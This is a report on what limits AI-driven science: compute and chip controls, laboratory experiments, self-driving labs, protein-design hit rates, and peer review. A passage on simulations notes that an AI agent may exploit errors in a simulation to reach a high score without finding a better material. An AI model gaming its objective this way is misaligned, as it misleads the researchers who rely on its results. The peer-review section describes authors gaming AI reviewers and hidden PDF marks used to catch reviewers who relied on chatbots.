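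Delays could also push data centres abroad. In the Carnegie model, a typical project takes 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The United States ranks second of ten countries for the value of a new data centre, but with a one-year delay it would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The model leaves out the war in the Gulf, which could easily erase the Emirates' lead.

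### The security case for control

Governments restrict chips and models mainly because AI systems could help people break into computer networks or design biological weapons. This problem is harder in science because the knowledge that helps a biologist design a better vaccine may also help someone design a more dangerous virus. A government can't take back a capability once many people have it. Chips are practical to control because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones.

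Phillips-Robins and colleagues at Carnegie fear that authoritarian governments would use advanced AI for repression at home and military dominance abroad. Such governments are also more likely to hide failures, which makes catastrophic accidents more likely if they lead in AI. The researchers want democracies to build faster than their rivals, but do not call for faster construction overall.

If a 30-day review sets scientists back no more than losing 11% of their compute would, preventing even a few serious attacks would justify it. The same is true of chip controls aimed at companies that train frontier models, because few scientists need that much compute. The case is weaker for controls on whole countries. A university in São Paulo may now have to wait for a licence to buy advanced chips, although nobody suspects it of anything. Secrecy adds to the burden, because scientists can't plan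 around rules they can't read.

The security argument gives little support to local bans. Residents of Trenton object to noise, water use and air pollution, which are reasonable concerns but unrelated to who controls AI. If the bans push data centres from Ohio to the Gulf, they could even worsen the geopolitical problem. How much depends on whether the country that hosts the chips controls the AI. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models suggests that the developer's home government may have more power over a model than the countries where people use it.

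### Whether scientists outside the labs lack compute

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University put this question to AI researchers in the United States in 2022. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey. CSET collected email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences and for 3,894 people in technical AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, from fewer than 2% of the people on its lists. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in universities.

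Respondents put talent first. When they rated what had mattered to their most significant recent project, 90% called specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. Asked what they would spend money on first if their budget doubled, 52% chose hiring researchers or programmers, and about a fifth chose compute. The budget question comes close to testing which input limits their research, although the answers also depend on what each input costs.

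Respondents also abandoned or rejected projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, though 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. University researchers reported using about as many hours of computing as those in industry, although their chips may have been slower. But the heaviest users worried most about compute, especially those at universities.

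The survey probably understates how much compute limited research, because people choose projects they can finish. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". A researcher who gave up on training large models years earlier would no longer report a shortage. Respondents also answered before ChatGPT's release, when AI could do much less of the programming they wanted to hire people for. Since then, programming help has become cheap and the most ambitious experiments have grown, so compute may now rank higher.

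Newer surveys cover different groups. The academic scientists OpenAI surveyed in 2026 still named time or staff most often, but they already had free use of a frontier model. In Britain, the consultancy Technopolis surveyed people who use computing for AI. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that almost half relied on local or private clusters, while national facilities supplied just under a third of academics' usage. The national facilities' true share may be lower, because their users were especially likely to answer.

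Most AI research still doesn't need a supercomputer. Bianchini and colleagues found that only about 1% of AI papers in 2024 acknowledged using high-performance computing. Their keyword search finds roughly two-thirds of such papers, so the true figure may be closer to 1.5%. The low share partly reflects what researchers could get, not only what they wanted. Garland's *While AI Data Centres Boom, Public Research Hits a Wall* calls Australia's main public computing scheme "heavily oversubscribed". But high demand for a free service is weak evidence of a shortage, and what researchers do when they get more computing time is better evidence.

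### What happens when researchers get more compute

*Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) provides the best evidence on this. It studies XSEDE, a network of American supercomputers that the NSF funded until 2022. Better projects tend to get more computing time, so simply comparing researchers who had more with those who had less would be misleading. XSEDE's rules let Boudou and McKeon avoid this problem.

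Each quarter, a committee of scientists judged how much computing time each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Administrators then used a formula to cut the recommendations to fit the supply. Each cut depended on the size of the recommendation, the share of the project's funding that came from the NSF, and how busy the machines were.

Suppose two chemists each need ten million units of computing time and have the same share of NSF funding. One applies in a quiet quarter and gets 95% of the recommended time, and the other applies in a busy quarter and gets 75%. The difference doesn't depend on the quality of their work, so if the first chemist publishes more, the extra computing time is the likely reason.

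Across 711 projects, giving researchers ten percentage points more of their recommended computing time led to about 15% more papers, or roughly one more for the average project, which produced 6.4. Going from 80% to 90% of the recommendation means 12.5% more computing time, so the number of papers grew by a slightly larger percentage than computing time did. Compute was therefore a binding constraint for these researchers under the definition used here.

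The estimate may be too high. Boudou and McKeon found most of the papers by searching for acknowledgements of XSEDE, so they may have missed papers by researchers with small allocations who ran some of their work on a university's own computers and did not mention XSEDE. They reply that these projects were usually too large for a university cluster. They also left out projects with no identifiable papers, although exclusion did not seem to depend on how much time a project had received. The larger limitation is that everyone in the sample had applied for supercomputer time, so the study provides little evidence about, for example, a biologist who uses a chatbot to read papers.

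Researchers with more computing time also moved into newer and less popular topics, including some they had never studied. Their papers received fewer citations but appeared in journals of similar quality. Boudou and McKeon suggest that unfamiliar topics attract fewer readers at first.

Bianchini and colleagues studied a much larger set, more than five million papers from 2000 to 2024. They called a paper novel if it introduced a term that later papers reused. They estimated how often different kinds of paper are novel, after adjusting for factors such as authors' affiliations and earlier citations.

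| What the paper used | Estimated chance of being novel |
|---|---|
| Neither AI nor high-performance computing | About 5% |
| One of the two | 7–8% |
| Both | 16% |

If the two effects added up, papers using both would be novel about 10% of the time. The actual figure is higher, which suggests that AI and supercomputers are complements. But Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation, because the best researchers and richest universities may have adopted both tools first. They also found that papers using both were unusually likely to be among the most cited, whereas additional computing time in the XSEDE study reduced citations. The two results concern different tools and years, but one would expect this contrast if part of the advantage in the larger study came from who the researchers were.

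Britain's AI Research Resource is a more recent case. Salmon summarises its first evaluation, which the consultancy London Economics published in November 2026. Researchers at 43 universities had used the resource for 414 projects, and about two-fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. These are users' own judgements, and we can't tell from them what the same people would have achieved with other computers.

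The evaluation's finding on demand is better evidence of what the limit is. During the period it covers, the resource had enough capacity for everyone who wanted to use it. If researchers are offered free supercomputer time and some goes unused, compute probably isn't what limits most of them, although some may not have known about the offer or had the skills to use it. Demand has since begun to strain capacity, partly because a government-backed fund now gives computing time to start-ups.

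### Who allots public compute

Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* explains why governments pay for shared scientific facilities, including supercomputers. These facilities are expensive to build but cheap to share, and no single university would use one enough to justify the cost. The main public programmes differ in how much they have built and in who chooses the users.

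| Programme | Computing capacity | Who decides on its use |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, with a twentyfold expansion planned by 2030 | The government, its research funding agency and universities |
| US Energy Department's INCITE programme | Time on Aurora, Frontier and other large machines | The Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories, after expert review |
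| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | A pilot that uses computers from agencies and companies | The NSF and its partners |
| US Genesis Mission | The national laboratories' supercomputers, joined in one platform | The Energy Department |
| EU AI gigafactories | Seven planned, with construction not yet started in June 2026 | Probably a mix of private operators and public funders |

The British machines are small by the standards of frontier labs. Isambard-AI cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, about 0.3% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Twenty times as many chips would be about 6%. Public machines also fall behind quickly. Salmon notes that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world rankings in a year, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

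The government has promised more than £1 billion for the expansion, four times what it spent on the first stage. Twenty times the capacity for four times the money would require about five times as much computation per pound. At the long-run improvement rate of 30% a year, that would take about six years, so the 2030 target is ambitious but not absurd.

Forecasts of British demand are less credible. Technopolis estimates that users in the UK need 33–40 billion H100-hours a year now and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. Meeting the current need would take about four million H100s running constantly, more than twice OpenAI's fleet. Technopolis estimates that national programmes meet around 15% of demand, which would be at least five billion hours a year, but Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million. Unless the 15% measures something other than hours, at least one of the estimates must be badly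 wrong.

In the United States, the INCITE program is the main way for outside scientists to get time on the Energy Department's largest supercomputers, according to Argonne National Laboratory. Proposals for the National AI Research Resource called for $2.25 billion in spending, mostly to give academics more compute, but the National Science Foundation began in 2024 with a much smaller pilot. President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order requires the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' computers, data and AI models, and to list at least 20 national challenges for the mission to work on.

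Europe has moved more slowly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the European Commission's gigafactories with OpenAI's campus in Abilene. In June 2025, the Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its gigafactories, and the Abilene campus received its first chips. By December, the campus was running about 100,000 chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals, which it later delayed. In November 2026, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe was planning seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

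How these programmes choose projects may matter as much as how many chips they buy. XSEDE gave researchers computing time for projects of their own choosing, and those with more time explored newer topics. A programme that reserves its computers for challenges chosen by officials might make faster progress on them, but its researchers would probably explore new topics less.

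## The case that experiments are the limit

Extra computing time is of little use to a biologist who is waiting for cells to grow. AI has made it much easier to generate ideas and analyze data, but most experiments take about as long as they did before, so some scientists think laboratory work now limits the pace of research.

The argument that experiments are the limit is about scientific results. It has little bearing on the growth of AI capability, because AI developers run most of their experiments on chips. Biology is the usual example of a field limited by experiments. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributed AI's slower progress in biology than in mathematics or physics to biology's dependence on laboratory work.

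### The scarcity inversion

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) asks what would limit science if AI became better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that needs only a computer. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, leaves open whether or when this will happen.

Research institutions have always had to ration experts' time, since a day a chemist spends writing code can't also be spent testing another idea. DeBardeleben argues that if AI ended this shortage, four others would replace it, and calls this change the "scarcity inversion". Somebody has to choose which questions deserve attention. Testing an idea takes physical access to instruments, materials and specimens. Somebody then has to validate the results to determine which claims the evidence supports. Finally,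 an institution has to decide whether to act on those claims, and answer for the consequences.

Experiments become the limit once producing another hypothesis takes far less time and money than testing it. Pure mathematics is an exception because a computer can both search for a proof and check it.

Los Alamos has an interest in this conclusion because its rare instruments, controlled materials and classified data become more valuable if the conclusion is right. But DeBardeleben concedes that national laboratories have no special advantage in problems that need only a computer and public information.

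### Ten thousand candidates and two measurements

DeBardeleben gives the example of a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. The number of candidates falls at each step, and each step uses up a different resource.

| Step | Candidates left | What the step mainly uses |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents propose compositions | 10,000 | Inference compute |
| Simulations rule out the weak ones | 40 | Compute, and past measurements to check the simulations |
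| The programme chooses some to make | 6 | Judgement, materials, technicians' time |
| The instrument schedule has room for some | 2 | Instrument time |

Researchers still have to check the two measurements against the instrument's calibration records, the way each sample was made and the assumptions in the simulation. A project leader may also have to choose between the candidate they would learn most from and the one that matters most to an urgent mission.

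The paper gives no success rates, but hypothetical ones show how much the filtering could help. Suppose ten of the 10,000 materials would survive, and eight of those ten are among the forty that pass the simulation. A material from the original list then has a 0.1% chance of surviving, while one of the forty has a 20% chance. Two measurements would find 0.4 successes on average instead of 0.002, making the instrument 200 times as productive.

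From that point, more measurements could add more successes than better predictions could. With perfect selection, both measurements would succeed, a fivefold increase. Measuring all forty candidates would find all eight good ones, a twentyfold increase. For small changes, though, instrument time and accuracy matter equally, because the number of successes is the number of tests multiplied by the success rate. Raising either by 10% gives 10% more successes. Another thousand proposals of the same quality would add almost nothing.

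If the simulation used for filtering leaves out something that happens at extreme temperatures, all forty candidates may also fail for the same reason, and better ranking would not fix this. DeBardeleben therefore wants laboratories to reserve some of their capacity for experiments that could show that the programme's assumptions are wrong.

### Whether AI will make testing cheap as well

Capable AI may make selection and validation easier, since both involve reasoning, and DeBardeleben accepts that AI can improve the analysis. But a model can't use a measurement that nobody has made, and it can't supply the authority or public legitimacy that has to come from an institution.

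The objection is strongest when it comes to choosing what to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz chose two drugs, and Google's AI agent Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. The result is encouraging but could easily be luck. If two of the five drugs were going to work whoever picked them, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. Google also chose this example to describe its own product, so it may not be typical.

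More systematic evidence is less favourable. DeBardeleben cites a study of automated methods for ranking hypotheses. Even the best method was far from reliable, although the study used hypotheses that researchers had already published.

AI might also avoid some experiments by using existing data. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) see value in this but point out that such data mostly reveal correlations. For instance, hospital records may show that patients who took a drug lived longer, but doctors may have given the drug to healthier patients. The researchers regard simulations as useful filters but poor replacements for experiments. An AI agent that searches for the highest score in a simulation may exploit an error in the simulation instead of finding a better material.

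Physical tests can become cheaper, however. Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. But the cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years after inflation, and clinical trials are a major cause. Anyone who claims that experiments are the limit therefore has to specify which kind of experiment.

### What scientists report

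The largest study of the question so far comes from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group. In September 2026, Codreanu and colleagues combined about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They used programs to filter the Gemini interactions, removing private and educational use, keeping the occupations that do most research, and then selecting the scientific work.

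Scientists used general models such as Gemini mainly for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised ones for predictions in their own field. Neither kind makes physical measurements. The survey results below come from the study and from two accounts of it, Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* and Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026).

| What scientists reported | Share | Out of |
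|---|---|---|
| Main bottleneck has moved to later stages in the past two years | 44% | All respondents |
| Growing backlog of untested hypotheses | 41% | All respondents |
| Constrained by physical experiments or data collection | Nearly a quarter | All respondents |
| The same | About a third | Physical scientists and engineers |
| More than a tenth of saved time goes on checking AI output | 89% | Those who save time |
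| More than a quarter of saved time goes on checking | 46% | Those who save time |

Scientists saved just under seven hours a week on average with AI and put most of that time back into research. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) notes that this average covers only people who reported a net saving, so the average for all scientists must be lower. If someone saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that time checking AI outputs, the checking takes an hour and three-quarters.

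A programmer can check code by running it, but a biologist may have to make a protein and test it. Health and life scientists reported spending the largest share of their saved time on validation. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble that even very good models will need human validation, at least in the short and medium term.

The growing backlog fits DeBardeleben's argument, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Adding a hypothesis to a list takes almost no effort, and most scientists had more ideas than they could test long before AI. The study did not measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses, although Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering. A list of 200 ideas would be a sign of scarce laboratory time if the ideas were good, but if they were mediocre, it might only reflect how easily a chatbot produces them.

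By the most direct measure, only about a quarter of scientists are constrained by experiments or data collection, so this limit is common but not universal. It also overlaps with the shortage of time or staff that about half the respondents in OpenAI's survey named, as when a laboratory's instruments sit idle because nobody is available to run them.

All these figures depend on scientists' own estimates. The researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted unusually frequent AI users, as Hall points out. Fifteen of the 18 authors are affiliated with Google or Google DeepMind. The company has an interest in finding large time savings. It has less interest in finding that scientists spend much of the time saved checking its products' output, though a laboratory backlog supports its case for more public spending on experiments.

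### Waiting for nature and waiting for a turn

A human cell that divides once a day needs 20 days to become a million cells. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes reach that number in under seven hours. Neither a better AI model nor robots can change these rates. More incubators would let a laboratory grow more kinds of cell at once, but each would take just as long.

Animals take much longer. A mouse is pregnant for about three weeks, and her young take another six or seven to mature, so each generation takes roughly ten weeks. To move a mutation from one strain of mouse into another, geneticists traditionally cross the animals for ten generations, which takes about two years. If they use genetic tests to choose the best parents from each litter, they need only about five generations, so better information halves the total time without shortening each generation.

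Other delays come from sharing scarce machines. A chemist may have to wait for a turn on a machine that fires X-rays or particles at a sample, and an astronomer for a place in a telescope's schedule. DeBardeleben adds that a specimen may need preparation and a facility may require a safety review before the instrument can run. More machines would shorten the queues for instruments, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that large facilities take years to build and cost a lot to run. If no suitable telescope is free during the first hours of a stellar explosion, later observations cannot replace the missing data.

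AI can still speed up such projects, especially when each experiment depends on the last. Suppose a biologist needs ten rounds of experiments, each with three weeks in the laboratory and one week of analysis and planning. The project takes 40 weeks. If AI does all the analysis and planning instantly, the project takes 30 weeks. If AI also chooses experiments well enough to finish in six rounds, it takes 18. Choosing better experiments saves 12 weeks, slightly more than the 10 saved on analysis and planning, but the remaining 18 weeks are all laboratory work.

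A laboratory could also run several rounds of experiments at once. This works when researchers can list the useful options in advance, as they can when comparing temperatures, but works poorly when the first result determines which experiments are worth running next.

### What self-driving laboratories can do

In a self-driving laboratory, robots mix, heat and measure samples, and AI uses the results to choose the next experiment without waiting for a person. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes robots working around the clock on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, though, as the title suggests, they still need people to fix them.

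Materials science suits this approach because many samples need the same treatment. A new platform at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany makes and examines thin films for solar cells and similar devices. *Automated Lab Speeds Up Material Development* describes the platform as a way to study thousands of material variants systematically.

A University of Toronto project gives a better idea of the throughput. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues used robots to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light hits them. One experiment had 96 reaction wells, each of which could hold a different recipe. It went through 19 robotic stages and included eight hours at 60 °C.

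Because the reactions take eight hours, the laboratory could finish at most three runs a day, or 288 samples, with one such plate in the incubator at a time. Ten incubators would raise the maximum to 2,880 samples a day, but the AI could still learn from a finished batch and plan the next only three times a day, however many samples the robots handled.

New kinds of experiment are harder to automate. Bai and colleagues explain that an ordinary self-driving laboratory runs experiments with the abilities it already has, and that adding a new ability usually takes specialist engineers. Their system is an attempt to give that work to AI agents, which build a digital copy of the equipment, write its control software, practise in simulation and then refine their skills on the real machines. People set the goals and approve the plans. In the quantum-dot experiment, the system developed procedures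 for handling liquids, sealing the plate and measuring the light. The team has yet to test whether reusing these skills will reduce the engineering needed for the next experiment.

James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. Such laboratories are of little use for field studies or rare natural events, because nobody can standardise the specimens or repeat the conditions. That excludes much of ecology, geology and astronomy, and a large part of medicine.

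Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive, Zou says. Britain's Materials Innovation Factory cost £81 million, according to Google DeepMind. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of automated facilities, an amount that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend on capital projects in about an hour. Automated laboratories could relieve the shortage of experiments in chemistry and materials science, but governments have hardly begun to pay for them on the scale of the data centres used to generate ideas.

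### Whether better predictions save experiments

Protein design is a good test of whether better models reduce the need for experiments, because laboratories can count how many designs work. Designers often want a binder, a small protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a molecule that helps a tumour hide from the immune system. They design many candidates on a computer, then a laboratory makes them and measures the hit rate, which is the share that stick.

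On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported hits against all five targets tested. GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, worked out the shapes of the proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose the candidates for testing. The protein company Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The hit rate therefore measures the models' combined performance, not GPT-6.2's alone.

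GPT-6.2's success rate is lower than the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model released in 2023. The two teams may have used different targets or definitions of binding, so the gap doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 is worse. But the result gives no sign that general models need fewer experiments than specialised ones.

The larger improvement came earlier, with models like RFdiffusion. Before them, designers using physics-based software typically had hit rates well below 1%. The table shows how many designs a laboratory must test at different hit rates to have a 95% chance of finding at least one binder, assuming each design has the same independent chance of working.

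| Method and target | Hit rate | Designs to test, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Older physics-based software (illustrative) | 0.5% | 600 |
| GPT-6.2 with specialised models, all five targets | 10.9% | 26 |
| RFdiffusion, original paper | 19% | 15 |

An average also hides large differences between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18 hits for IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, but only one for TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells. If Onava tested about 64 designs for each target, the hit rates were 28% and 1.6%. At the TrkA rate, a laboratory would need to test about 190 designs.

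Better models have therefore cut the number of tests per binder by a large factor, perhaps forty between the first and last rows of the table. The saving in time is smaller, because a laboratory can test many designs at once. Two standard 96-well plates would hold all 190 designs for the hard target, and one would hold the 26 for an average target. Once a batch fits on a plate, a higher hit rate saves materials but very little time.

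Changing a protein that already works is much easier than inventing one. When OpenAI's models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) still bound. For pieces of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 (66%) did. These rates are not comparable to the 10.9%, because the models started from molecules that researchers already knew would bind.

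OpenAI also has a stronger internal model. On a computer benchmark in which a protein has to contain a specified structure, 43.7% of its designs succeeded, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The internal model may also have a higher hit rate in the laboratory, but finding out requires making the proteins and testing them.

Predictions of this quality also depend on earlier experiments. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over several decades. Few other fields have a comparable collection, and a model can't learn much about materials or cells that nobody has measured. In those fields, running more experiments now may reduce the number needed later.

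Binding is also only the first test. The protein has to avoid sticking to much besides its target, remain stable, have the intended effect on living cells and be safe. Checking each of these properties takes further experiments, and a protein that passes every test is still only a candidate for clinical trials.

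## The case that the institutions of science are the limit

A protein that passes every laboratory test still can't become a treatment until an ethics board approves a trial, hospitals sign contracts, patients enrol and a regulator reviews the results. Even research outside medicine needs a funder to pay for it, referees to judge it and other scientists with time to read it. Some researchers argue that these rules and habits now determine how much of AI's output becomes knowledge that people use.

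The argument that institutions are the limit applies to scientific results rather than to AI development, since a frontier lab can adopt a better training method without waiting for a journal or a regulator. The case is strongest in medicine, where approvals and trial recruitment take years. The evidence that AI is flooding science with bad papers or narrowing the range of topics scientists study is much weaker.

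### Why more output might not mean more progress

In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that AI could even slow science down. They found little sign that major discoveries were coming faster, although the number of papers had been doubling every 12 years. In 1970, about 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes had appeared in the previous 20 years, but by 2015 the share had fallen to 50%.

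One explanation Narayanan and Kapoor favour is that scientists can read only so many papers. When a field publishes more, its readers fall back on work that is already famous, and an author who departs from that work risks being ignored. Universities add to the problem by hiring and promoting people partly on the number of papers they write. If AI makes papers easier to produce, there will be more of them for the same readers. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that researchers will use AI tools they don't understand well enough to catch the errors, and will solve problems without learning what they need for the next one.

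The argument is weakest in how it measures progress. The Nobel figures could also reflect committees working through a longer backlog of old discoveries. The argument was also about the AI of mid-2025, although it was meant to answer predictions about much stronger systems.

More recently, they have put less weight on AI doing harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, they agree with sceptics that clinical trials take years and would delay any cures AI might find, but they go on to ask how to make testing faster.

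In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, Channing and Ghosh (2025) describe four obstacles: poor communication between AI researchers and other scientists, too much attention to narrow applications, scattered data and unequal access to infrastructure. Their most concrete complaint is that universities undervalue work on data when they hire and promote, even though a good dataset can be useful for decades and most models are soon out of date. Both work at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, so they have some interest in this conclusion.

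Their best example is CASP, a recurring contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins and the organisers score the predictions against laboratory measurements. Channing and Ghosh credit the contest's clear problem and consistent scoring with preparing the way for AlphaFold. The contest probably did help, but it would have achieved much less without decades of measured structures to learn from.

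A third version comes from the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* applies his account of the Industrial Revolution to AI. Earlier bursts of invention had petered out, but Mokyr argues that this one lasted because people who knew why techniques worked began to exchange knowledge with people who used them. James Watt's letters to the chemist Joseph Black helped Watt understand the steam engine, and Watt's trouble with condensing steam turned Black's attention to latent heat.

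AI makes it much easier for engineers to learn what scientists know, but it does little to get engineers' unexpected findings back to scientists. The essay describes how Toyota engineers found in 2020 that solid battery materials were cracking in a way existing theory had not predicted. Academics at Vanderbilt University used the finding to revise the theory, which gave the engineers better design rules. Companies usually keep such failures to themselves, but there are ways around this. In one project, ten drug companies improved their predictive models using 2.6 billion confidential data points without pooling the raw data.

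Mokyr's account is plausible, but there was only one Industrial Revolution, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth the letters caused. The account also concerns growth over generations, so it helps little in judging what limits science this year.

### How many extra papers AI has produced

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about overproduction, the first visible effect of AI should be more papers. Scientists do use AI to write. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that language models had modified up to 22% of the content of computer science papers by September 2024, and up to 9% in mathematics and the Nature journals. A newer detector, described in *MELD* (2026), flagged 47% of papers in one AI category in January 2026 and 30% in June. Authors may have used AI less, or newer models' writing may be harder to detect.

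It is harder to show that these authors publish more because of AI. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints up to June 2024. It treated authors as AI users from the first month a detector flagged one of their abstracts, then compared their output with that of similar authors who were never flagged. The AI users' output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the archive. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, which makes sense if AI mainly saves people the effort of writing in a second language.

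Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this method produces an apparent rise in output even when there is none. Suppose an author consistently averages two papers a month and a detector flags 30% of papers at random. The month before the first flag has no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be a quiet month, with an average of 1.4 papers. Later months average two again, so output appears to have risen by 43%.

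They then replaced the detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", and saw about the same rise. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accepted that the problem was real and tried methods that avoid it. The table converts the results to approximate percentages.

| Method | Apparent rise in output |
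|---|---|
| Original study, three archives | 36–60% |
| Renault and colleagues' replication, one archive | 43% |
| The same, with ordinary words in place of the AI detector | 45% |
| The same, with papers from before ChatGPT | 12% |
| Reply: AI users in early 2024 compared with early 2022 | 17–25% |
| Reply: control group that includes future AI users | 7% |

The 17–25% estimate has no control group, so it includes any general growth in publishing. The 7% estimate is probably too low, because some authors in the control group had started using AI by the end of the comparison. The true figure for the models of 2023 and 2024 seems most likely to be between the two, although Kusumegi and colleagues stress that none of their estimates proves cause and effect. Today's models can do far more of the work, so the effect may be larger now.

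An increase of 7–25% in the number of papers would inconvenience readers but hardly overwhelm them. If everyone wrote 25% more papers and read no more than before, the average paper would lose a fifth of its readers.

The effect on quality is also mixed. Before AI, complex prose was a weak sign of a good paper, but Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI-assisted preprints with more complex prose were less likely to be published. Editors can therefore no longer rely on complexity to help sort submissions. But *MELD* compared abstracts submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, and found that acceptance rates were about the same except among the 10% that looked most like AI writing. Moderate use of AI therefore seems to be a poor guide to a paper's quality.

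*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for wider damage in the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Apart from a rise in words such as "underscore", most trends in vocabulary, structure and length continued much as before 2022. The proportion of scientific terms even grew. This is good evidence against a general decline in how well papers are written, but counting words can't show whether a paper's claims are true.

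### Whether AI can review what it helps to write

AAAI, another large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as for 2025. AI-assisted writing can explain only part of the increase, since the number of people working on AI has also grown. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that the conference needed more than 28,000 people to handle the papers, nearly three times as many as the year before.

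AI could help overloaded referees by reviewing papers too. AAAI tried this with a system that checked each paper in stages, for example by running code to test calculations and searching the web for earlier work, and then criticised and revised its own draft review. In less than a day, it reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review, for under a dollar each. People still wrote their own reviews and made the decisions.

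In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews contained more errors and more nitpicking. About half of the committee members agreed that the AI had missed something a person would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of a paper. The respondents were volunteers and OpenAI donated the computing, but the drawbacks respondents reported make their praise more believable.

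AI reviews are less welcome when nobody has asked for them. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, 21% of which a detector had labelled as fully AI-generated. These were slightly more alike than the other reviews, and the difference was larger in an experiment with AI reviewers on 60 papers. Similarity makes each additional review less useful because it is more likely to repeat points already made.

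Human scores were also better at predicting which papers the conference accepted. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranked them correctly about 82% of the time and the average AI score about 71%. The test probably favours human reviewers, because they wrote most of the reviews and so had more influence on the decision.

A more serious problem is that authors can game an AI reviewer. Baumann and colleagues gave a model the text of a paper and an AI review of it, and asked for a rewrite. The new version scored 0.45 points higher with AI reviewers, although the science was the same. If conferences relied on such scores, authors would have a reason to rewrite every paper this way, and the scores would soon be a worse measure of the science.

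Rules against AI reviewing are hard to enforce. ICML, a third AI conference, hid marks in its PDFs that would appear in a review if the reviewer had pasted the paper into a chatbot. It caught some reviewers who had explicitly agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers as a result.

AI can easily produce comments on papers, including some that people miss, but conferences still depend on people to decide which papers deserve attention. It is less clear that this holds back discovery. In fields where authors post preprints, other scientists can read and use a result long before a referee approves it, so a slow review delays careers and prizes more than it delays knowledge. Doctors and medical regulators can't skip review so easily, because they need to trust a result before acting on it.

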